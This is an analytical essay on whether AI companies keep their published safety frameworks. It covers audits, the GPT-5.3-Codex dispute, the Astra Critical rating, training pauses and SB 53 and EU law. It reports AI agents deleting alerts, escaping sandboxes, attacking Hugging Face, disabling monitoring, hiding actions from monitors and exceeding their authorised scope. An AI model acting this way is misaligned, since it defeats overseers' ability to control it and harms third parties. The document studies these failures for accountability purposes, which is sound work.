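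Most outside work so far is near the bottom of this scale. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, for example, used internal evidence but also relied on written assurances that METR could not check. The employee-level access that Anthropic gave METR in October 2026 looks closer to AAL-2, but whether it provides that much assurance will depend on how METR uses it and what METR can publish. A reader who sees "audited" in a company's announcement should ask what level of assurance the audit reached and what assumptions it relied on.

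Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically if any of them changes. For example, METR and Redwood's estimate of how much agent traffic OpenAI's monitoring could cover might go out of date, because OpenAI was expanding the system while they measured it. A company's governance might need a deep review only occasionally, but a new model or a serious incident should prompt another check, and automated tests could detect changes in between.

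The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work and influence if companies accepted it. That is a reason to look closely at the recommendations, but in its most ambitious parts the paper acknowledges that auditors don't yet have the methods they would need.

### Where the comparison with financial audits breaks down

Companies already show their most sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. Brundage and colleagues use these examples to argue that AI companies could do the same under controlled terms. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that secrecy makes outside review impossible. Homewood and colleagues note that in 2017 every company in the S&P 500 stock index used one of the four largest accounting firms, so even competitors can trust the same few firms with their secrets.

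But a financial auditor compares a company's accounts with rules it did not write. These rules specify, for instance, when a company may count a sale as income, so two auditors who examine the same sale should usually reach similar answers. AI has no such settled rules for deciding how dangerous a model is or how strong its safeguards must be, so an auditor could truthfully report that two companies had followed their own frameworks, even if one framework required far less than the other.

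Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong reasons for companies to meet them. They warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise without good standards. The AEF-1 standard helps with part of the problem by covering the conditions under which evaluators work, but it does not settle how capable a model can be before a company must stop.

Evidence is also easier to confirm in finance. An auditor who doubts a company's bank balance can ask the bank, but a reviewer who doubts an AI company's monitoring logs has few outsiders to ask, because the company runs the models, the computers and the logging system. External testers can confirm when they received a model and what they found, but not what employees did with it. Annual accounts cover a completed year, whereas an AI company may have replaced its model by the time the review is published.

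Financial auditing also shows how payment can compromise independence, since the company being audited usually pays the auditor. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between AI companies and their auditors.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

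Without settled standards, a watchdog and OpenAI interpreted the same promise in opposite ways in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated it High in cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI launch to receive that rating. The model had reached the warning score on all three of the company's main hacking tests and completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI was not certain that the model met the definition of High, but gave it that rating because it could not rule this out.

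For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal Codex use for five months, but it reviewed the model's actions only after they had happened. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on the risks of internal use.

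The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its promise. The accusation had legal weight because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argues that OpenAI needed the safeguards because the model was rated High, and that it did not appear to have them. The group adds that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

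OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model is High in cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

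### Which reading fits the text

The disputed rule appears in a table with columns for the capability threshold, the risk, and the safeguards. The requirement in the safeguards column has no condition about autonomy. But in the risk column, OpenAI explains that a model might get around the company's own controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI is in effect applying that condition to the safeguard too.

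There is a reasonable case for doing so. The last column's heading describes the safeguards as specific to the risk, and safeguards against misalignment would address only one risk in that row, the one involving autonomy. That danger would be much smaller if the model could not act alone for long. OpenAI had also never applied the rule differently, because none of its earlier launches had been rated High in cybersecurity.

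The wording better supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI stated the threshold and the requirement without mentioning autonomy in either. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says its potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment report for models that are High or Critical in any tracked area. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity rule adds little to that passage. Before the dispute, AI Lab Watch had read the rule much as the Midas Project did, although it added the word "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", according to Nolan.

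OpenAI's reading also depends on the model's capacity for long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no robust test or threshold. It instead used substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on a computer. The evidence in the OpenAI system card is mixed. CAISI saw the model continue to make progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, the model found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts it had triggered and then completed the task. But it solved none of the challenges in an Irregular test that requires planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, and Apollo Research found that it rarely acted deceptively.

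OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it considered long-range autonomy absent because the model had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. The framework did not clearly require the same caution for autonomy, so this inconsistency doesn't prove a breach, but it seriously weakens OpenAI's defence.

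The disagreement may also be smaller than it seems, because OpenAI's framework allows it to argue that a misaligned model is safe if the model lacks the ability to cause harm. Even under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might have complied by presenting its evidence of the model's lack of autonomy in a formal safeguards report and having the advisory group approve it. Outsiders could then have asked for that report, instead of having only a note about what the company had meant.

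### What evidence would settle it

Several questions are mixed together in this dispute, and each needs different records.

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI mean to include autonomy when it wrote the rule? | Drafts and comments from before April 2025, and the recollections of the people who wrote them | The board's safety committee, a reviewer with access to internal records, or the state |
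| Did OpenAI use this reading before it knew the model's rating? | Dated compliance checklists, messages and advisory group records | The same people |
| Was the model in large-scale internal use? | The number of employees and agents using it, and what they could access | OpenAI, or an embedded evaluator with access to usage records |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Long, realistic tests with a pass mark set in advance | OpenAI, or an outside tester with the model and enough computing power |
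| Were there adequate safeguards? | Monitoring settings, alerts, limits on the model's access and any safeguards report | OpenAI, an embedded evaluator or the state |

Drafts that applied the safeguards to every model rated High would support the Midas Project's reading, and a comment from 2025 explaining that autonomy was also necessary would support OpenAI's. If the records showed that nobody had considered the question until the model was nearly ready, a reviewer would have to rely on the published wording. Evidence that the model was highly autonomous would make the argument about wording unnecessary, because both readings would require the safeguards.

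The state has the strongest means of getting the internal records. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation, so even a government may not get everything it asks for. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

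No authority appears to have ruled on the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by early December 2026. In February, the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Press accounts connect the office's November lawsuit to the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, not to the February release, and no court has ruled on that suit.

Later events weakened OpenAI's defence for its newer models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly worked independently for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". The attack is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, because different and more capable models carried it out. OpenAI has apparently not published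 the clearer wording it promised either, since version 2 of the framework is still the latest, so the next reviewer would have to interpret the same sentence.

### Five kinds of departure

The word "violation" covers conduct that varies widely in seriousness and in how easily an outsider can prove it. Some of the following may not be breaches.

| Departure | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
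| Missed deadline | A company promises to publish changes to its framework within 30 days and takes 60 | The text of the promise and two dates |
| Missing report | xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had committed to | The promise, and a search for the report at the time of release |
| Absent safeguard | A company uses a model without the monitoring its framework requires | Internal records, or a test that shows the safeguard is not there |
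| Favourable reinterpretation | A company adds a condition to a rule after learning that a model would otherwise trigger it | The original wording, and evidence of how the company understood it earlier |
| Amendment just before the event | A company raises a threshold a week before releasing a model that would have crossed it | Both versions of the framework, the dates, and test results from before the change |

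Anyone can spot a missed deadline, but a report that arrives a week late may do no harm. A report that never appears is more serious if outsiders needed it to check a release decision. A missing safeguard is the departure most likely to cause harm directly, and it is usually the hardest to see from outside. If the Midas Project's reading is right, GPT-5.3-Codex is a case of a missing safeguard.

On the public evidence, OpenAI's reading is better described as a favourable reinterpretation. That label describes the reading's effect and does not imply bad faith, since people often notice that a rule is unclear only when they first have to apply it. A reviewer can reduce the room for argument by asking whether the company wrote down its interpretation before it had the test results, and whether it would have accepted the same interpretation from a competitor. When the records do not answer these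 questions, the reviewer should report the ambiguity and say what each reading would have required of the company.

A company may amend its framework without breaking any promise, so the timing of the amendment matters most. Anthropic removed its promise to define the fourth safety level, but it did so seven months before the release the promise would have applied to, so outsiders had time to notice and object. They have no such chance if a company makes the change a few days before a release, or after seeing results that would have triggered the old rule. In either case, a reviewer should judge the release against both versions of the framework and publish both answers.

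## The record so far: when plans changed what companies did, and when they did not

Companies have published safety frameworks since September 2023, long enough to compare some of their promises with what they later did. The table lists the main cases other than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Case | What the plan required | What the company did | Who found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
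| Seoul pledge, February 2025 | Publish a framework by the next AI summit | Ten of sixteen signatories fell short of the full pledge | A watchdog, from public documents | Poor grades but no penalty |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Report publicly on safety, with no fixed date | Google published its report weeks after the first release | Anyone who looked for the report | A complaint by UK legislators |
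| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Third-level safeguards, unless Anthropic could show that the model didn't need them | Anthropic applied them at release | Anthropic, in its own tests | A release with stronger safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | A halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level | OpenAI stopped some work and restricted the release | OpenAI, in its own tests | A release under a framework it had not updated |
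| Training pause, summer 2026 | No clear duty to pause | OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and its largest run for longer | Hugging Face, the victim of the attack | Stricter isolation and monitoring |
| Training pause, September 2026 | A review of safeguards that had failed | OpenAI stopped its frontier training for 11 days | OpenAI | Repairs, then a restart |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI shelved the planned release | OpenAI, in its own tests | A public acknowledgement in November |

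### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul pledge had until 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. The Midas Project (2025) graded all sixteen and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

Some of the ten had published a framework but left out part of what they had promised. Meta and xAI were among them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes both in its March 2025 list of companies with a published framework, though it marks xAI's as a draft. The Midas Project also found vague risk thresholds at every company, including those that had met the deadline.

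Four more companies later joined the pledge, bringing the total to twenty. In August 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, so at least eight signatories still had none. Some of those may have been the later signatories, which had less time to write one.

Several of the laggards had made little progress by the summer of 2026. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework, and Mistral got an F for frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's index. xAI had finished its draft but fell from fourth to seventh in the index's overall ranking, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

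A company that ignored the pledge risked only its reputation, and that risk was small if few people were checking. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post from the time of the summit, called the pledge nearly the best one could hope for. But it said that people mostly noticed which companies had a plan, and paid almost no attention to what existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them.

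### Google's late report and the White House pledges

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report on it until weeks later. A group of UK legislators complained that this broke the company's Seoul commitments. The delay mattered because people were already using the model before outsiders could read how Google had tested it. But the legislators' case that Google had broken its commitments was weaker, because the text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments requires companies to report publicly but sets no deadline for a report on a particular model. Google had also labelled the first version experimental. A company that can choose both the label and when to publish the report can put a model into wide use and still say that the report isn't due.

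The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were also hard to check. They covered testing, security and transparency, among other things. Researchers later scored companies on them, but had to rely on what the companies disclosed. A company that published nothing about how it protected its models' weights might have done very little, or might have done a lot and kept quiet to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore reflect openness more than whether companies kept their promises.

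### Claude Opus 4 gets the stronger safeguards

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is probably the clearest case of a framework changing what a company did. Anthropic's policy at the time let it keep the lower safeguards only if it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold for dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could not show this for Opus 4, so it applied its third-level measures, which made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked more requests for help with such weapons.

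This case has fewer competing explanations than the later ones. California had not yet passed its law, no Anthropic model was known to have broken into another company, and no outside tester had publicly demanded the safeguards. Anthropic acted on the results of its own tests, when its policy required it to. But it had a reputation for caution to protect, and it might have added some of the measures without a written policy. The policy didn't stop the release, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready in time.

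OpenAI describes a similar episode from June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts as its models approached the High level in biology.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It formally rated the model Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

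The evidence for that rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included the answers, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built one attack that escaped a hardened browser's isolation and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

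Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was still in force, so an outsider can compare OpenAI's actions with its text:

| What the framework asks for | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold | OpenAI announced stricter controls more than three weeks before the formal rating |
| A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for Critical | OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest. It described its new controls but published no general standard for Critical |
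| Safeguards during development, whatever the release plans | OpenAI reports isolated test environments, limits on network access and wider monitoring |
| A finding by the Safety Advisory Group that the safeguards are sufficient for release | OpenAI announced that they were sufficient, but did not mention the group in *Path to Astra* |
| An updated framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | OpenAI still linked to the 2025 version when it announced the rating |

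The second row is the hardest to judge because the answer depends on when the duty to halt began. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the August assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI had put many of its safeguards in place by the time it assigned the formal rating on 1 September, so if the duty began only then, the company may have had nothing left to halt. But under that reading, a company could always avoid a halt by finishing its safeguards before assigning the rating.

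The duty might instead have begun on 7 August, when OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out, and by the same logic it should have treated Astra as Critical from that day. Development should then have stopped until OpenAI had specified the new standards. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, while some training and testing that met the new requirements continued. Continuing that work would comply with the framework if OpenAI had already written those requirements as its Critical standard.

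OpenAI also restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. Four days later, it announced that it was rating the Astra line Critical, its most dangerous category. OpenAI says the new safety and security requirements were in place when the run restarted.

The release terms are better evidence that the framework had some effect, because companies do not usually choose to sell products that interrupt their customers' work. OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defensive work to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

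OpenAI's figures suggest that the safeguards improved. In its tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection might catch some of the requests that the models did not refuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulation, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot tell how rare such attacks by Astra must be.

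Coggins and colleagues argued in 2025 that OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee any measure that would reduce risk. The Astra case is consistent with this, since OpenAI's leaders could have decided differently, but it also shows that a plan can influence a company without binding it. OpenAI had written down in 2025 what would count as Critical, so in August 2026 its leaders would have found it awkward to ignore results that came so close to the definition.

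### Two pauses in training

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended research use of its frontier models in any job that could run code or use tools with a path to the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked the other jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

The Preparedness Framework did not clearly require this pause, because OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when the attack happened. Tests OpenAI ran afterwards led it to believe that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, it already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them where the agents were working.

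The new controls did not fully work. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training its most capable models. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration errors in OpenAI's services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

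OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a determined agent could have found a more difficult one. Some of the findings were useful beyond OpenAI, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

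OpenAI promises in the framework that if there is reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. It does not promise to stop training in the meantime, so when it did stop in September, at considerable cost, it did more than the clause requires. But it did not announce the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks later, so outsiders could not ask beforehand whether the repairs were good enough.

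### A model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

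This is the strongest kind of evidence that a safety process can constrain a company, because OpenAI gave up a planned product. It is weaker evidence about the published framework, because OpenAI had not published the standard that the model failed, the test results or the passing score. The framework has no threshold for staying within scope, although OpenAI can count a model's failure to follow instructions against it when judging whether its safeguards are adequate. A reviewer can't tell whether the framework required OpenAI to hold the model back or the company's leaders simply decided that a release would be unwise.

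The report also appeared during the September pause, when OpenAI had stopped much of its work with frontier models. The results may have been bad enough on their own to stop the release, or OpenAI may have been stricter because of the recent escape.

### What made the companies act

Anthropic's own tests led to the stronger safeguards on Opus 4, and OpenAI's own tests led to Astra's Critical rating. In the Astra case, OpenAI announced its doubts within a day of reaching its conclusion and cited a specific threshold in its plan. It also promised that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model, but credited none of them when it explained the rating. Outsiders may have been among the unnamed experts who took part.

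Incidents led to the pauses, though OpenAI has described the reasons for the first pause in different ways. On 18 August it said it was slowing down because of both the Hugging Face attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the same day that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the attack to strengthen its infrastructure, and did not mention Astra's test results as a reason. It did not say in either post when the pause began. The date would help settle how much the framework contributed, because a pause that began in July could not have been a response to tests OpenAI ran in August.

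Outside testing led to more limited changes. OpenAI fixed the jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5, and says it repaired all the flaws METR and Redwood found that affected its production safeguards. One vulnerability METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Anthropic corrected a risk report after questions from METR. These changes were useful, but no outside test clearly delayed a release or stopped a training run in any of the cases in the table.

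METR and Redwood may have had more influence than the public record shows. They finished their work inside OpenAI on 11 August, a week before the company announced its wider monitoring. OpenAI may have acted on their findings, or it may have already planned the change after the attack in July. Only internal records could show which happened.

The effects of press coverage and legal pressure are also hard to isolate. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. Journalists, independent researchers and families suing the company had already given it reasons to be more open. Any of them could have prompted the change, as could OpenAI's own wish to be trusted.

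Written promises to pause explain little of the restraint AI companies showed in 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers correctly complained that the four top-ranked companies had weakened or dropped these promises. Over the next three months, OpenAI still paused training twice and held back a model. Anthropic reportedly delayed training by six weeks that year. An escape that a company could not deny seems to have affected its behaviour more than the wording of its plan did. Such restraint is useful while the incident is fresh in memory, but if the restraint fades, outsiders have little in writing to hold the companies to.

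### Breaches nobody could see

The record includes only cases that became public. Outsiders can easily notice a missing framework or a late report, but a company can skip an internal review without leaving any sign outside. The record therefore probably overrepresents failures to publish compared with failures to carry out internal steps such as reviews.

Even the Hugging Face attack might have gone unrecorded if Hugging Face had not noticed it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escapes in the preceding weeks. According to IBTimes UK, the state also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government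 websites in June.

The number of reported cases rose once people began looking for them. OpenAI has reported more than 80 losses of control to the state and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they don't show how many of the cases broke a promise in its framework. They also depend on monitoring that could fail. In October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

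This makes it risky to rank companies by their known failures. Suppose one company has ten breaches and the public learns of two, while another has four and the public learns of three. The second company is safer and more open but looks worse. OpenAI accounts for much of the 2026 record partly because its agents attacked another company, and partly because it then searched its logs, let investigators in and faced a state lawsuit. A competitor with the same problems but none of this scrutiny could have a cleaner record.

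The record of restraint is distorted too. Announcing a pause or a cautious rating makes a company look responsible, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced most of the favourable cases themselves. Companies may say nothing when an internal reviewer delays a launch or a team abandons a model that outsiders have not heard of, so frameworks may have prevented more than the public knows. Outsiders cannot estimate how often a plan worked or how often a company ignored it without routine access to the decisions companies did not announce.

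## What the law can do when a plan is not followed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. It also lets the state see some decisions that companies do not announce. Other laws also cover the same conduct. The European Union sets duties that apply regardless of what a company has promised, and California relied on laws against deception and public danger that are much older than AI when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

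### How SB 53 turns a plan into a duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers raised the threshold and removed the audit requirement to address opponents' concerns.

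The main duties are these:

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | Large developers | A review at least once a year | The public |
| Publish and justify any material change to the framework | Large developers | Within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers, though only large ones must cover risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | No later than the model's deployment | The public |
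| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |

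Some of the disputes of 2025 would be simpler under these rules. Google could no longer defend its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that nobody had set a deadline. It might still argue that it had offered an experimental version mainly for evaluation, which SB 53 does not count as deployment.

The law is much less strict about what a framework contains. A company must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, internal use and the use of third parties to assess risks. The company doesn't have to set its thresholds at any particular level or hire an outside evaluator for any particular model. Its report on a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used none can meet this requirement by saying so.

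A company can still change its framework shortly before a release and publish the new text afterwards, but it must now give a reason. If the reason is false, the state may be able to treat it as a misleading statement about how the company manages risk.

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

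Outside red-teaming can affect whether a company can defend a false safety claim by saying it believed the claim was true. If a company announces that its safeguards reliably block help with biological weapons and a tester then finds a jailbreak, the company can use that defence. It would be hard to sustain if the tester had reported the jailbreak to the company a week before the announcement. An evaluator's dated report can therefore be important evidence in court even if the public has never seen it.

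Under SB 53's good-faith exception, a company that honestly misread its own framework, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.3-Codex, has a defence if the state accuses it of misleading people. The law provides no equivalent defence if the state accuses the company of failing to follow the framework, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The disclosure rule covers a company's own framework and model reports, but not evaluators' reports. OpenAI, for example, did not let METR and Redwood disclose redactions in the public summary of their summer pilot.

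### Incidents that nobody has to report

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts too, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

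Under that definition, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. No public account describes deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale. The state could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. OpenAI could answer that they exploited flaws in the test environment without deceiving anyone, or that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the losses of control that OpenAI later reported to California may also have fallen outside the definition.

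The public will see little of what companies do report. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but it will combine the details and remove the names, so outsiders could see whether incidents have increased but not which companies had them. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a researcher who finds one does not have to wait for the company to report it.

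### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that their company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this but don't have to be right. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

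An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief before the case ends, and the company cannot suspend that order by appealing. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

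SB 53's whistleblower protection depends on whom the employee tells. The law lists the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators or journalists, so the researchers OpenAI dismissed after disputes about their contact with outside safety organisations could not rely on this protection for those conversations. It might cover warnings they gave their managers. California's general whistleblower law also applies, including to employees SB 53 does not cover.

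The law also does not regulate evaluators' own contracts. A METR researcher who discovers a breach inside a company is not its employee, so SB 53 does not protect that researcher from losing access. Adding independent evaluators to the list of those who can receive protected reports, and protecting evaluators who report to the state, would fill both gaps without making any trade secret public.

### Other states and the question of audits

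SB 53 deals mainly with compliance and the truth of a company's claims. A regulator can check that a framework mentions all ten subjects, but the law makes no one responsible for deciding whether the framework is good enough. Other state measures assign these responsibilities differently.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, an idea California removed from SB 53.

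SB 813 and AB 1405, two California measures of September 2026, are about the people who check AI companies. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI systems, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against some injury claims. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct.

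| Measure | Does it test compliance? | Does it test adequacy? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, through the attorney general | Hardly, beyond a list of subjects |
| RAISE Act | Yes, through the state | Only to a limited extent |
| SB 315 | Yes, through annual audits | Only if the auditor applies a standard beyond the company's own plan |
| SB 813, as introduced | Partly, because a certifier could withdraw a certificate | Yes, by the certifier's standard |
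| AB 1405, as introduced | No, it regulates auditors | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes |

Certification could reward companies for doing more than following their own plans, but it also brings back the problem of developers paying their assessors. If several bodies can certify the same model, a developer has reason to choose the most lenient one. Rules on auditors' conduct would reduce that problem, so the two California measures are more useful together.

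### The European duties do not depend on a promise

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", even if their own frameworks promise less. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's limit. The provider must evaluate the model, including by documented adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware.

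The Code of Practice details the Act's requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show compliance, while one that does not sign has to show compliance some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a framework must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities and explain why the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. The company must estimate when its models will pass the next tier. At least once a year, it must also assess separately whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, including every departure and the reasons for it. The company sends the result to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

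The company still writes this assessment itself. A separate rule requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. Either exception could become a loophole. Deciding that a model is "similarly safe" requires a judgment about what the evaluator would test, and a company that starts looking for evaluators late may find that none are available. But the company must give the AI Office its reasons, which it would not have to do under a voluntary framework.

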